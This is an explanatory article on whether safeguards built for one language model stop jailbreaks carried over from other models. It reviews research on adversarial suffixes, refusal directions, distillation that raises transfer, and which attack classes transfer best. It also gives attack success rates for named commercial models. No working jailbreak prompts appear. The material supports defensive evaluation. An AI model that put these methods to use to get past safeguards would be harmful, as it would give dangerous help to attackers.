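# Do AI safeguards tuned to one model stop attacks that transfer from others?

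## What does it mean for a safeguard to be tuned to one model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost anything in it. Some answers could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures in or around a model that aim to stop it from giving dangerous help. People who want that help look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

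A developer usually builds a safeguard for one model and tests it on that same model. But attackers can search for a jailbreak on whichever model is cheapest to experiment with, then try it on the model they want to use. Good results in the developer's tests don't show whether the safeguard would stop such an attack, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this.

### Where each safeguard acts

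*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. Access safeguards keep dangerous users away from a system, system safeguards limit what someone with access can get out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new jailbreaks appear. Research on transferred attacks mostly concerns system safeguards, which act at different points as a request is processed.

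Requests are often screened first by a safety classifier, a separate detector that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. A classifier placed before the model sees only the user's prompt. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* that this avoids running the model on a bad request but misses prompts that look innocent until one reads the answer. In their tests, Llama Guard 2, a classifier built on Meta's Llama model, was given only the prompts and caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated method had produced against a large Llama model. A classifier placed after the model has more information because it also reads the answer, but the model must generate that answer in full even if it is then blocked.

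The model sits between the two and has defences of its own. Refusal training teaches it, by example, to decline harmful requests. Adversarial training trains it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. To add a circuit breaker, the developer retrains the model to divert its internal activity when harmful content starts to form. All three defences are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

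Other measures act after the user has the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which the model writes a short safety assessment after each response, including a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Such monitoring can lead to action against the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn users that they may lose access if they get around safeguards.

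Stricter safeguards usually bring over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, which let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe and so also block some benign work. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is a small example of tuning, because Anthropic chose the setting with a particular model and a particular view of its dangers in mind.

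### How researchers measure a jailbreak

The source model is the one on which an attack or defence was developed, and the target model is the one on which it is then used. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was found on. In Cai and colleagues' formal definition, a prompt *p* transfers from an original model to a new one when both *c*(*f*<sub>orig</sub>(*p*)) and *c*(*f*<sub>new</sub>(*p*)) are true, where *c* is a judge that decides whether a response is harmful. The definition does not require the two models to share a developer, size or design.

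*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the transfer attack that worries defenders most. The attacker refines a prompt on a source model whose weights they can fully access, and sends nothing to the target model during that process, so the target's developer has no failed attempts to notice. Models with publicly downloadable weights work well as source models, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that their developers cannot patch a weakness once the weights are out.

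Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The rate depends on the judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) used two. The first counted any reply of at least ten characters as a success if it contained none of 30 stock refusal phrases, even if the reply was useless. The second was a language model that read the reply. Across 79 models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86, which is good enough for ranking models but less informative about how dangerous any one of them is.

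Even careful scoring leaves errors. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI checked their automated scorer against 600 attempts that people had labelled. The scorer missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. A scorer like this understates the ASR when jailbreaks are common, but can overstate it when nearly every attempt fails, because false alarms can then outnumber misses.

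What counts as one attempt also matters. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, ran a public contest in November 2026 in which 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, so a safeguard with a low ASR per attempt can still do poorly against a persistent attacker.

An attack is static if it is fixed in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", apply that term only to attacks that involve repeated searching against the live target. They count a scripted follow-up message as static because the attacker wrote it before seeing any reply. They did not test adaptive attacks, which they considered too expensive to run at scale. A transferred attack can have features of both kinds, because the attacker may have adapted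 it at length on the source model before sending it to the target as a fixed prompt.

### Two meanings of "universal"

People call a jailbreak universal either because it works across many requests or because it works across many models. UK AISI uses the word in the first sense, for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests on a given model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Here, a *universal jailbreak* means a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, on one system. A *cross-model jailbreak* is one that works unchanged on models from several developers.

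UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but it did not report that any single jailbreak worked on all of them. In one pair of tests, a publicly known technique broke the first system in ten minutes, while breaking the second, released six months later, took more than seven hours of expert work and a new attack.

Severity scales mostly grade the first sense. Anthropic's draft scale uses "universality" for the number of distinct offensive tasks a jailbreak unlocks, and none of its four axes counts other developers' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a similar draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak earns the top mark for scope if it works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.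 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system for jailbreak reports, is an exception. It bases 25% of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the fidelity of the output.

### What the usual test leaves out

Suppose a developer builds a defence on model A, and another company runs model B. Researchers have one set of attacks found on A and another found on B. The table gives invented attack success rates for every combination.

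| Model under attack | Attacks found on A | Attacks found on B |
|---|---|---|
| A, no defence | 60% (usually reported) | 30% (usually missing) |
| A, with the defence | 3% (usually reported) | 18% (usually missing) |
| B, no defence | 25% (usually missing) | 55% (known, if at all, to B's developer) |
| B, with the defence moved from A | 15% (usually missing) | 45% (usually missing) |

The developer of A would publish the fall from 60% to 3% and could fairly call it a large success. But attacks from B have a success rate six times higher against the same defence. If the defence is moved to B, it barely reduces the success of attacks that exploit B's own weaknesses. The published figure is still true, but it covers only one of four questions.

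The rows without a defence show how well the attacks transfer on their own. Attacks often weaken when moved to another model, so a low ASR in the right-hand column may only mean that they never transferred. On one set of harmful requests, Wertheizer and colleagues found that transferred attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time before the researchers added any defence, which left little room for a defence to show an effect.

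Published evaluations tend to fall in the upper left of the table. Helm and colleagues write that most jailbreak defences are "designed and validated on a single model", and that nobody had systematically studied whether defences transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues say much the same of defences that work on a model's internals, including circuit breakers. OpenAI's recent *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that an adaptive attack's average success rate fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The attack tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than dangerous advice. Adaptive testing is demanding, and the result is impressive, but both numbers come from OpenAI's own models. FAR.AI notes that developers generally compare a model with its predecessor, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against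 Biological Misuse* says that the field has no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

Some researchers do fill the other cells. Wertheizer and colleagues report a "self" ASR, for attacks developed on the defended model, next to a "transfer" ASR for attacks from 19 other models. Helm and colleagues work on the bottom of the table. They call a defence optimised on a model if, out of a set of candidates, it gives the lowest ASR on that model. They then move it to a target and measure the drop:

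Δ = ASR(target, no defence) − ASR(target, defence chosen on the source model)

This is about as exact as the meaning of "tuned to one model" gets. It fits defences that a developer chooses from a set of options, such as a protective instruction added to the prompt, which anyone can copy word for word to another model. A classifier can also be moved, though its training examples and blocking threshold may reflect the model it was developed with. A circuit breaker consists of changes to A's weights, so moving it to B means repeating the training recipe there, perhaps with new settings. Wertheizer and colleagues, whose defence also changes the weights, chose some settings separately for each model they protected.

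Outside testers can partly remedy this by using attacks that the developer didn't choose. Gray Swan tests 54 models on the same private set of jailbreak attempts for chemical misuse, which it draws from public competitions. But it scores each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show which defence stopped an attack or whether that defence would help another model.

### Narrow validation and correlated failure

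The table describes narrow validation, in which the developer has tested a defence against attacks from too few sources to know how well it works. A second problem is correlated failure, the tendency of two safeguards to fail on the same attack more often than they would by chance.

Narrow validation and shared failure can each occur without the other. Suppose two developers face the same 100 attacks, and each one's defence fails on ten. In the first case, each developer has tested only the attacks found on its own model and believes that its defence almost never fails. Both defences have been validated too narrowly, but the ten attacks that beat one are all different from the ten that beat the other. In the second case, both developers have validated their defences properly by running all 100 attacks, and have published the 10% failure rate, but the same ten attacks beat both defences.

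Real systems give some support for treating correlated failure and narrow validation separately. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled static attacks on several leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So models exposed to the same attacks don't necessarily fail on the same ones. These counts are evidence about correlated failure, but they provide very little about narrow validation because they don't show how each developer had tested its safeguards.

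Engineers encountered correlated failure long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites work on common-cause failures in reliability engineering and Knight and Leveson's experiment, which found that errors in separately written versions of a program were not independent. Safeguards can fail together even without a shared design. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven defences around one model and attributes much of the overlap among some of them to the requests, because certain harmful answers are easier to extract than others whichever defence is in place.

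A safeguard monoculture exists when many developers' safeguards share weaknesses because the developers built or tested them in the same way. Narrow validation can contribute to one. If every developer trains and tests against the same public collection of attacks, all of them may miss the same gap despite good test scores. Wider testing fixes narrow validation, but it would reveal a shared gap without closing it. To close it, developers could adopt a common layer (a defence, dataset or minimum standard that several of them use) or deliberately keep their safeguards different. They could also practise coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to every affected developer and delays publication until they have had time to fix it.

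## Why do attacks found on one model work on another?

In the mid-2010s, computer-vision researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that the same altered picture often fooled other classifiers too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews theories of why attacks transfer. Some researchers looked for an explanation in the distribution of the data, and others in the complexity of the models or the similarity of their gradients, which show how a small change to the input alters the error. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different models tend to learn the same fragile features, so a change that fools one model also fools the others.

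In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that chatbots had the same problem. They ran a search program on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find adversarial suffixes, short strings of apparent nonsense that make a model answer a harmful request. They then tried the suffixes on closed models. Cai and colleagues put the success rates at over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Those models are several generations old, but the experiment showed that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it from attack.

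Later attempts at transfer had mixed results, and nobody could say in advance which attacks would work on which models.

### Attack strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether transfer can be predicted from how strongly an attack works on the source model and from how similarly the source and target models represent text internally. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in all.

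A judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker). Angell and colleagues define the *strength* of a jailbreak as the average of its ten scores and its *success* as the highest of the ten. A prompt that fails nine times and works perfectly once has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. This distinction matters because a model's answers to the same attack can vary widely. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

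To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They then compared the lists from two models, A and B:

similarity = (neighbour pairs that A and B share) / (neighbour pairs that appear in A, B or both)

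If two models both place questions about baking close to questions about chemistry, they share those pairs, even if their raw internal numbers look nothing alike. Angell and colleagues used only harmless prompts so that the measure would not pick up the models' refusal mechanisms.

A statistic called AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target. It is the chance that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. Across all 380 ordered pairs of models, no pair with highly similar representations had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one. Similar representations therefore seem to be enough for an attack's strength to carry over, but they aren't necessary.

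The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. I put little weight on that because only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

AUROC measures whether the ranking of attacks carries over from one model to another, not how often the attacks succeed. Two models that both resist nearly every attack could still produce a high AUROC.

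This correlation could have a hidden cause, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. They used distillation, training the source model (the student) to imitate the answers of the future target (the teacher). The student saw the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions but none of its answers to harmful ones. To keep its safeguards, it also trained on its own refusals.

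They did this with three pairs of models from different families. The largest gain came from distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, given that similarity rarely exceeded 0.5 among the original 20 models. Distillation within a family had almost no effect.

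Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the target. This held for all three pairs and at every strength threshold, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new attacks optimised on the student. The experiment is better evidence of a cause than the correlation is, but three pairs is a small sample, and the rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity. Training also changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student, so some of the improvement could come from selecting different attacks.

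As with other transferred attacks, the target's developer would see only harmless requests and no failed jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix this by strengthening safeguards inside the weights, and they recommend external classifiers. But they didn't test any, and a classifier is also a model whose representations another model might share.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

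Whereas Angell and colleagues compared whole models, Ball and colleagues looked at how individual attacks affect a model's internal activity. They optimised 100 adversarial suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

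Their analysis builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues about refusal. If one averages a model's internal activity over harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones, the result is a *refusal direction*. Adding it to the model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. Ball and colleagues define the "push" of a suffix as the distance it moves a request back along this direction:

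push = **a**<sub>request</sub> · **v** − **a**<sub>request + suffix</sub> · **v**

Here **a** is the model's internal activity and **v** is the refusal direction. The study also measured how far the suffix moved the activity in all other directions, how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before the suffix was added, and how similar in meaning the old and new requests were.

Similarity of meaning explained at most about 5% of the variation in success, and push mattered much more. When push was the only measure considered, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Push remained the largest factor on three of the four models when the other measures were included. On the fourth, Vicuna, the request's own alignment with refusal mattered more.

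Ball and colleagues then changed the search program to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but too much weight on push made the attack worse. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that a larger push helps attacks succeed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied only the harmless context around it. The attack success rate closely followed the model's position on a refusal-related axis (a correlation of 0.94), though this doesn't show that the position caused the change in success rate.

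Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Push again predicted success when suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, so few attacks worked that no factor was statistically significant.

This asymmetry is hard to explain by similarity alone. Similarity between Llama and Qwen is the same in both directions, yet attacks from Llama, the better-defended model, transferred more successfully. Angell and colleagues would not have seen this effect in their main analysis because they averaged the two directions for each pair. The asymmetry may arise because an attack that beats a strong safeguard is more than strong enough to beat a weaker one.

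### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internals

Not every attack transfers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that change a model's input can transfer, while attacks that directly change its internal representation generally can't unless the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

Suppose two people have the same city map, but one has turned it sideways. The instruction "go to the station" leads both to the same place, but "move your finger three centimetres to the right" doesn't, because "right" is a different direction on each map.

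Gupta and colleagues make this precise with two simple networks. The first turns an input *x* into an internal representation φ(*x*) and computes its output as *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*). The second uses the representation *Q*<sup>−1</sup>φ(*x*) and the output weights *Q*<sup>T</sup>*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

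An attack on the input replaces *x* with *x* + δ. Both networks still agree on this new input, so the attack transfers perfectly. An attack on the internals adds δ to the representation instead. That changes the first network's output by *w* · δ but the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ), which is usually a different number. If *Q* is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the original, is roughly

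√(2 / π*H*)

where *H* is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that comes to about 1.2%. Half the time the effect even points the wrong way. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran experiments.

Researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made for, but attacks that changed the internal layers worked much less well on new classifiers. The researchers also attacked the internals of language models with "soft prompts", strings of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. These rarely affected independently developed models, but they transferred well among 13 versions of one small Llama model that had gone through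 different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The representations of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

That last figure is compatible with the considerable similarity Angell and colleagues found between model families, because the two groups used different measures. Rotating a model's whole representation changes its cosine similarity to another model's but leaves its neighbour lists the same. Two models can therefore group the same prompts together even when their coordinates are unrelated.

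This matters for circuit breakers and other defences that work on a model's internals, because they depend on the coordinates that model uses. A direction that signals danger in one model would probably mean nothing in an unrelated one. A text jailbreak enters through the input and doesn't depend on those coordinates, so unusual internals give the target little protection against it. Internal attacks and internal defences have a better chance of carrying over between models that share a base model. Whether defences do carry over is a separate experimental question, which Helm and colleagues approach through the similarity of models' behaviour.

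### The case of image jailbreaks

In 2024, two groups, one led by Schaeffer and the other by Rando, tried to build images that would jailbreak several chatbots that accept pictures. The images worked on the models the researchers had optimised them for and on almost no others. Schaeffer's group saw little or no transfer even after optimising one image against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain this failure to transfer.

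Many of these systems consist of an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that translates between them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the image, once it has passed through the adapter, acts more like a change to the language model's internals than like ordinary input. They found that adapters from different models produced dissimilar representations of the same image. When they skipped the adapter and optimised the representation it would normally produce directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks on the same family of systems also transferred, but unevenly. Suffixes optimised on two models had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others, and they appeared to do better where the underlying language model was the same.

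The failure of image attacks to transfer in 2024 no longer seems like reliable protection. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a single image, optimised on a smaller stand-in model, that achieved an average ASR of 32% on commercial models across many harmful requests. That is well below the best text attacks, but far above the near-zero transfer of two years earlier. A developer who had left image inputs lightly defended because of the earlier studies would now be vulnerable.

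### Which classes of attack transfer

In *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attacks by building them on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and trying them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). They report the average ASR on the targets and a transfer ratio, which is the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. The table groups their results by attack class.

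| Class of attack | Attacks tested | Average ASR on targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by a model's output probabilities | 1 | 43% | 0.46 |
| Conversations over several turns | 1 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Prompts that another language model writes and refines | 2 | 28–30% | 0.65–1.34 |
| Human-designed persuasion or disguise | 4 | 11–36% | 0.42–2.62 |
| Small edits to the text | 2 | 4–23% | 0.42–1.32 |
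| Exploits of particular model quirks | 2 | 4–19% | 0.14–0.95 |
| Variations on fixed templates | 1 | 8% | 0.31 |

Attacks that exploit a quirk, such as poor handling of an unusual encoding, tend to work only on models that have that quirk. Attacks that exploit something most chatbots do, such as continuing a text in the way it began or helping with a task that looks innocent, transfer to more models. This general pattern makes sense, but several classes contain only one attack, and the four persuasion attacks differ from each other more than most of the classes do.

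An attack can have a high transfer ratio and still rarely succeed on the target models. The attack with the highest ratio, 2.62, succeeded only 11% of the time on the targets. Its ratio is high because its success rate on the sources, which is the denominator, was even lower. Xu and colleagues think that ratios above 1 arise when the source has better safeguards than the target, which fits the asymmetry between Llama and Qwen.

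All three targets are also fairly small open models. An attacker would more often want to transfer an attack from an open model to a leading commercial one, which the transfer table doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues separately ran each attack directly against ten models, and the results suggest that averages can mislead here. The probability-guided search at the top of the table succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, which included o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The multi-turn attack's success rate varied less, from 25% to 80% across the ten models.

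### Shared representations or thin safety training?

One explanation, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023), is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than a model can understand. A model may learn to refuse a harmful request in plain English but still answer the same request when it is written in an unusual form. If many developers train on similar safety data, their models will have similar gaps, and the same attacks will work on them. Angell and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and that attacks transfer because models share that flaw.

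There is good evidence that the coverage of safety training data affects how often attacks succeed. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on a public set of harmful requests, and the average attack success rate on those requests fell from about 60% to 32%. It fell by almost as much, 26 percentage points, on new requests that had little overlap with the training set. They also suggest that multi-turn attacks work so widely because safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges, though they did not test this.

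Results from tests across languages are more mixed. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared two jailbreaks on GPT-4o in ten languages. The first obtained unsafe answers 15% of the time in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali, which looks like a gap in safety data coverage. The second ranged only from 44% in Spanish to 65% in Arabic, and it worked 61% of the time in English, where safety data is presumably most plentiful. *IndicJR* (2026) also found that jailbreaks carried over from English into every South Asian language it covered. Attacks based on the format of the request succeeded 68% to 77% of the time on average, depending on the language. Thin coverage of a few languages can't explain attacks that work across so many.

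*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether coverage alone decides which jailbreaks work. If it does, two models with the same training data and the same safety training should fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated the results between models.

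| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Two models from the same training run failed on almost exactly the same prompts. Models from separate runs on identical data shared clearly fewer failures, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The gap between the first two rows was almost the same when Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other safety data. So which jailbreaks work depends partly on something that forms during a particular training run and that the data doesn't determine. This is hard to explain by coverage alone. It fits well with an explanation based on representations, since models from the same run start safety training with identical internals.

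In the bottom row, even models with different pretraining data had a correlation of 0.779. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, an unrelated model failed to refuse about 92% as often as the first. This overlap may come partly from common safety training, and partly because some requests are easy to refuse and some attacks are strong against every model. When Chang and colleagues removed the general effects of attack template and request from one group of prompts, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the overlap between unrelated models therefore seems to come from the overall strength of the attacks, while the finer pattern of failures is specific to each run.

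These were small models, and the measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. The automated judge also missed many refusals, so its average failure rate of 53% was too high. A correction based on human labels lowered it to 28%. The difference between same-run and separate-run models remained when the researchers labelled a sample of answers themselves.

The two explanations are more compatible than Angell and colleagues' wording suggests. Gaps in safety training can help determine where a model is weak, while similar representations make different models weak in the same places. The distillation experiment fits this reading, because a student that learns to represent text as the target does also becomes more useful for finding the target's weaknesses, whatever caused them. If this is right, broader safety training should reduce the number of attacks that transfer, but some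 would still transfer as long as models learn similar representations.

Chang and colleagues tried 91 attack templates on models trained in separate runs on the same data. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on another only 27% of the time. When testing a model retrained from scratch, a developer therefore can't assume that the most effective attack on the old model is still the most effective, even if the data hasn't changed.

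## How far do today's models share the same weaknesses?

Chang and colleagues trained small models whose only safeguard was refusal training. Commercial developers use different training methods and often add classifiers, so their models might share fewer weaknesses. Several groups have tested this by running the same attacks on models from many developers. Some attacks work on many models, but a few developers' systems resist nearly all of these attacks.

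### 1,500 attacks on four leading models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rebuilt most of them instead of copying published prompts, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, and the rest modify or extend an attack. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the researchers tested two samples. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their flaws) built another 500 by hand. The red-teamer chose techniques that tend to work in practice but didn't tailor them to any one model.

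The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 more, and if it passed again, it was tested on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on three quarters of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

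| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated scorer misses so many real jailbreaks that an attack that worked every time would score about 76% on average, just above the threshold. The zeros seem more reliable, since people who read 200 randomly chosen attempts on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

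At least 116 of the 500 expert attacks that Timm and colleagues tested on both Grok and Gemini were universal on both models. They don't report the overlap, but 385 attacks were universal on one model and 231 on the other, a total of 616, which is 116 more than the number of attacks tested. These are cross-model jailbreaks, although an attack might have worked for chemistry on one model and cybersecurity on the other.

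This overlap doesn't prove that the two models' safeguards fail together more often than they would by chance. If their failures were unrelated, about 178 of the 500 attacks would still work on both, because each model fails so often. The true number could be anywhere from 116 to 231, so the correlation could be positive or negative.

Individual techniques also had mixed results. Timm and colleagues report three that raised the attack success rate on both models in every domain, and three whose effect varied with the model and domain. Expertise mostly made existing weak points easier to exploit. The ten combinations of these two models and five domains fell in almost the same order of weakness under random and expert attacks (a correlation of 0.93).

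### What the cost estimates measure

The $58 for Grok is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it's reliable. This attacker screens each candidate on a few requests, then tests the promising ones on about a hundred:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

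The estimate also gives less weight to near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Across the four domains where random search found any jailbreaks, the estimated cost of one ranges from $102 to $206 on Grok and from $307 to $581 on Gemini.

The $14,200 for Claude and GPT is instead a minimum cost, which Timm and colleagues calculated from a search that found no successful attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks of that kind would work, and this limit on the success rate implies a minimum cost. A larger search that still found nothing would give a higher minimum, even though the model would be no safer. The figure also applies only to attackers who combine techniques from the same collection, and someone with a better method might pay far less.

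### Different protection in different domains

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert attacks produced ten on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each system blocked them before the model generated an answer. All four systems blocked at least 80% of biology requests. For radiological and nuclear requests, Claude's system blocked all of them, while the other three blocked between 0% and 20%. All four developers therefore seem to have screened biology requests strictly, but only Anthropic did so for all five domains.

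The two models with no universal jailbreaks appear to rely on different defences. Claude's outer barrier blocked every plain chemical request, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked less than 3% of them. Sol still resisted all 1,500 chemical attacks, so its protection there must come mostly from the model's own refusals or from later checks. An attack that beats one of these models might therefore still fail on the other.

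### One template on 23 models

Testing a single unchanged prompt on many models gives more direct evidence of shared weakness. In September 2025, an independent safety researcher found a jailbreak template that combined already public techniques and let a user insert any harmful request. The researcher later tested it with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks on 23 models from seven developers, which did not include OpenAI.

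A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. Only a score of 1 counted as a success, so partly useful answers counted as failures. The table shows most of the results.

| Developer | Model | ASR with reasoning off or low | ASR with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
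| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | no reasoning mode |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
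| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13% | 0% |

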